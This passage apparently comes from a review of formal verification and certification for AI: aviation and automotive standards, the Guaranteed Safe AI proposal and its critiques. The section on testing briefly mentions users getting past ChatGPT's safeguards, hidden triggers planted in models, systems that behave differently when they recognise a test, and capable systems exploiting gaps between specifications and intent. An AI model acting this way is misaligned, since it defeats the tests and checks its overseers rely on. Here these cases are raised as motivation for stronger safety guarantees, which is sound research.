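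In November 2025, EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which it says proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU's AI Act. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported a three-month consultation on the proposal, the first of two. EASA told Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that the second will connect the general framework to existing aviation rules. EASA's (2026) list of recent work for a September 2026 conference includes the first proposal but not the second.

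That list also includes a proposed third issue of the concept paper, released in June 2026 and open for comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026). It adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and systems that operate with little or no human involvement. According to the conference paper, the agency does not simply extend its software rules because the behaviour of a learned system "may be difficult to describe fully through flow-down of requirements". Spanfelner and colleagues described the same problem for cars in 2012.

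Industry and regulators are also writing a joint standard, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the page of the European committee responsible, still lists it as a draft, planned for publication on 31 December 2026. In August 2025 the target was June 2026, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the seventh draft. The first round of voting had produced about 1,800 comments.

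That draft covers only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before use. The first issue also covers no equipment above level C on aviation's scale, which runs from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level E, where it has no effect on safety. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA would initially accept no learned components at levels A or B either.

A proof does not raise this limit. The standard would not cover a small network at level B even if a team had proved every property of it, but it would cover a network at level C supported only by test results. The limit makes sense if the authorities doubt the other links in the chain, since no proof about the weights removes those doubts. The presentation also describes safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". This description fits a detector with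 a permitted error rate better than it fits Property 3, which a single input can refute.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started from individual projects instead of general guidance. Its main example is a Collins network that suggests an efficient cruising altitude to the pilot. Collins chose a level D function so that both sides could work out what evidence to require without much risk. It submitted a description of the network and its operating domain, the training data and process, and test results. The FAA then agreed on a way to show compliance, and made no allowance for the network being only a small part of a larger system.

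Bezzecchi and colleagues say the FAA worries that the draft standard focuses on the development process rather than the finished model. The agency wants evidence about the deployed system, including its expected error and its sensitivity, meaning how far the output moves when an input changes slightly. A verifier can prove a limit on sensitivity, but expected error is statistical and depends on the operational profile.

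A trained network with fixed weights normally gives the same output for the same input, although some of the debate treats learned models as inherently unpredictable. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), for example, quotes an earlier EASA report as saying that the link between requirements and implementation is "statistical rather than deterministic", and takes this to mean that a neural network does not behave deterministically. The link is statistical because training makes the required behaviour likely without ensuring it. A proof removes that uncertainty for the one property proved.

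### What the car standards ask for

The car industry has no equivalent certificate for a learned component. The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 recommends formal verification of software units at ASIL C and D, but does not "highly recommend" it at any level. Its tables of methods were written for code, and a proof about a network's weights fits them only by analogy.

ISO/PAS 8800, which covers AI components, is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue before there is enough agreement for a full standard. Safety requirements under it can be error rates, as in Hawkins's stop-sign example. Bensalem and colleagues complained that safety standards give high-level principles and leave concrete methods to interpretation, and this is true of ISO/PAS 8800. A manufacturer can therefore offer a proof as evidence but must explain in its safety case how the proof supports the claim.

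### Extending guarantees to advanced AI

Some researchers want a similar chain of argument for AI systems far more capable than a speed controller. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose that such systems should come with a quantitative safety guarantee built from three components:

| Component | What it provides | In the speed example |
|---|---|---|
| World model | A mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings | One second to react, braking at 5 m/s², a stationary obstacle |
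| Safety specification | A mathematical description of which effects are acceptable | The car never reaches the obstacle |
| Verifier | A proof or bound, which others can check, that the system meets the specification in the world model | A proof that v + v²/10 is at most d |

A verifier checked Properties 1 and 2, but there was no world model, so nobody noticed that the car could not stop. Under the proposal, society would also decide how much risk is acceptable, ideally through collective deliberation.

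Besides a proof that harm is impossible, Dalrymple and colleagues accept as a guarantee a reliable upper limit on the probability of violating the specification, or an estimate of that limit that becomes accurate with more computation. The guarantee can also cover the AI together with the hardware and software around it, so a team could leave a huge network unverified and prove a property of a small guard that checks its actions.

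**The case against relying on tests.** Their main argument is that testing advanced AI leaves too much undiscovered. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for several months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of release. Someone could also hide a trigger in a model that testers have almost no chance of finding, much as four test distances missed the spike. A capable system might recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. A proof for all inputs would cover those that testers never tried.

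Statistics about past use can also be a poor guide to future failures. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car that drives a million miles without intervention, from which one might infer a failure rate below one per million miles. That record supports the inference with only about 63% confidence, and 95% would require three million miles without a failure. The inference also fails if conditions change, for instance because other drivers learn to be more aggressive around such cars. Dalrymple and colleagues expect powerful AI to change its own surroundings in this way.

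The paper cites bridges as a precedent. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory helped reduce the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade. Bridges are a favourable case, however, because engineers know what loads to expect and a bridge does not act to exploit gaps in their calculations.

Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that nobody can model the world well enough to prove safety against the most serious threats. Physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. Even with such rules, a prover would need data about starting conditions, which nobody can measure accurately enough.

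The usual remedy is a cautious model that includes every outcome that might be possible. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this where it is feasible, and they want the model to allow for uncertainty that nobody can assign probabilities to. In the car example, a more cautious model lowers the highest safe speed. At 100 metres, that speed is 27 m/s if the brakes always deliver 5 m/s², 20 m/s if the model must also allow for wet roads (2.5 m/s²), and 9.5 m/s if it must also allow for ice (0.5 m/s²).

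That example has one uncertain number. A model of what an AI system's advice might lead people to do has far more. The strongest form of the doubt seems to be that a wrong model gives a false guarantee, while a model cautious enough to include every conceivable reaction may only be able to certify doing nothing, which makes its guarantee true but useless.

Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 proposal, replied in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) that the approach covers a range of guarantees and does not depend on strict proofs about the whole physical world. This is consistent with the original definition, which allows several world models or a probability distribution over them. Her reply answers the claim that the project is impossible in principle. For an open-ended system, though, someone still has to show that the true situation is among the models considered.

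A formal rule against harming people needs definitions of harm and of causing it. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that neither is easy to formalise in general, though theoretical proposals exist. They suggest defining harm separately for each context or using several specifications at once. They also warn that a capable system will exploit the gap between what people specified and what they intended. The speed network left such a gap between 0 and 7.5 metres even though it was not optimised against its properties. Learning the specification from data is another option, but then the proof is only as good as a second network, as with neural predicates.

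Yoshua Bengio, another co-author, has since pursued a version that relies less on proof. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that learns to explain the world without pursuing goals in it. It could guard against harm from another system by estimating the probability that an action will cause harm and blocking the action if that probability is too high. Because the world model is itself learned, the safety argument has to account for its errors.

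The tool-call guards of 2026 come closer to the original idea, on a small scale. In LEANGUARD, the world model is a record of events and the contents of a company's database, the specification is a written policy, and a computer-checked proof covers every possible history. This works because the database contains nearly everything the rules refer to, and every change to it passes through the guard. The proof does not cover a danger that the records or the policy leave out, as in the spa booking.
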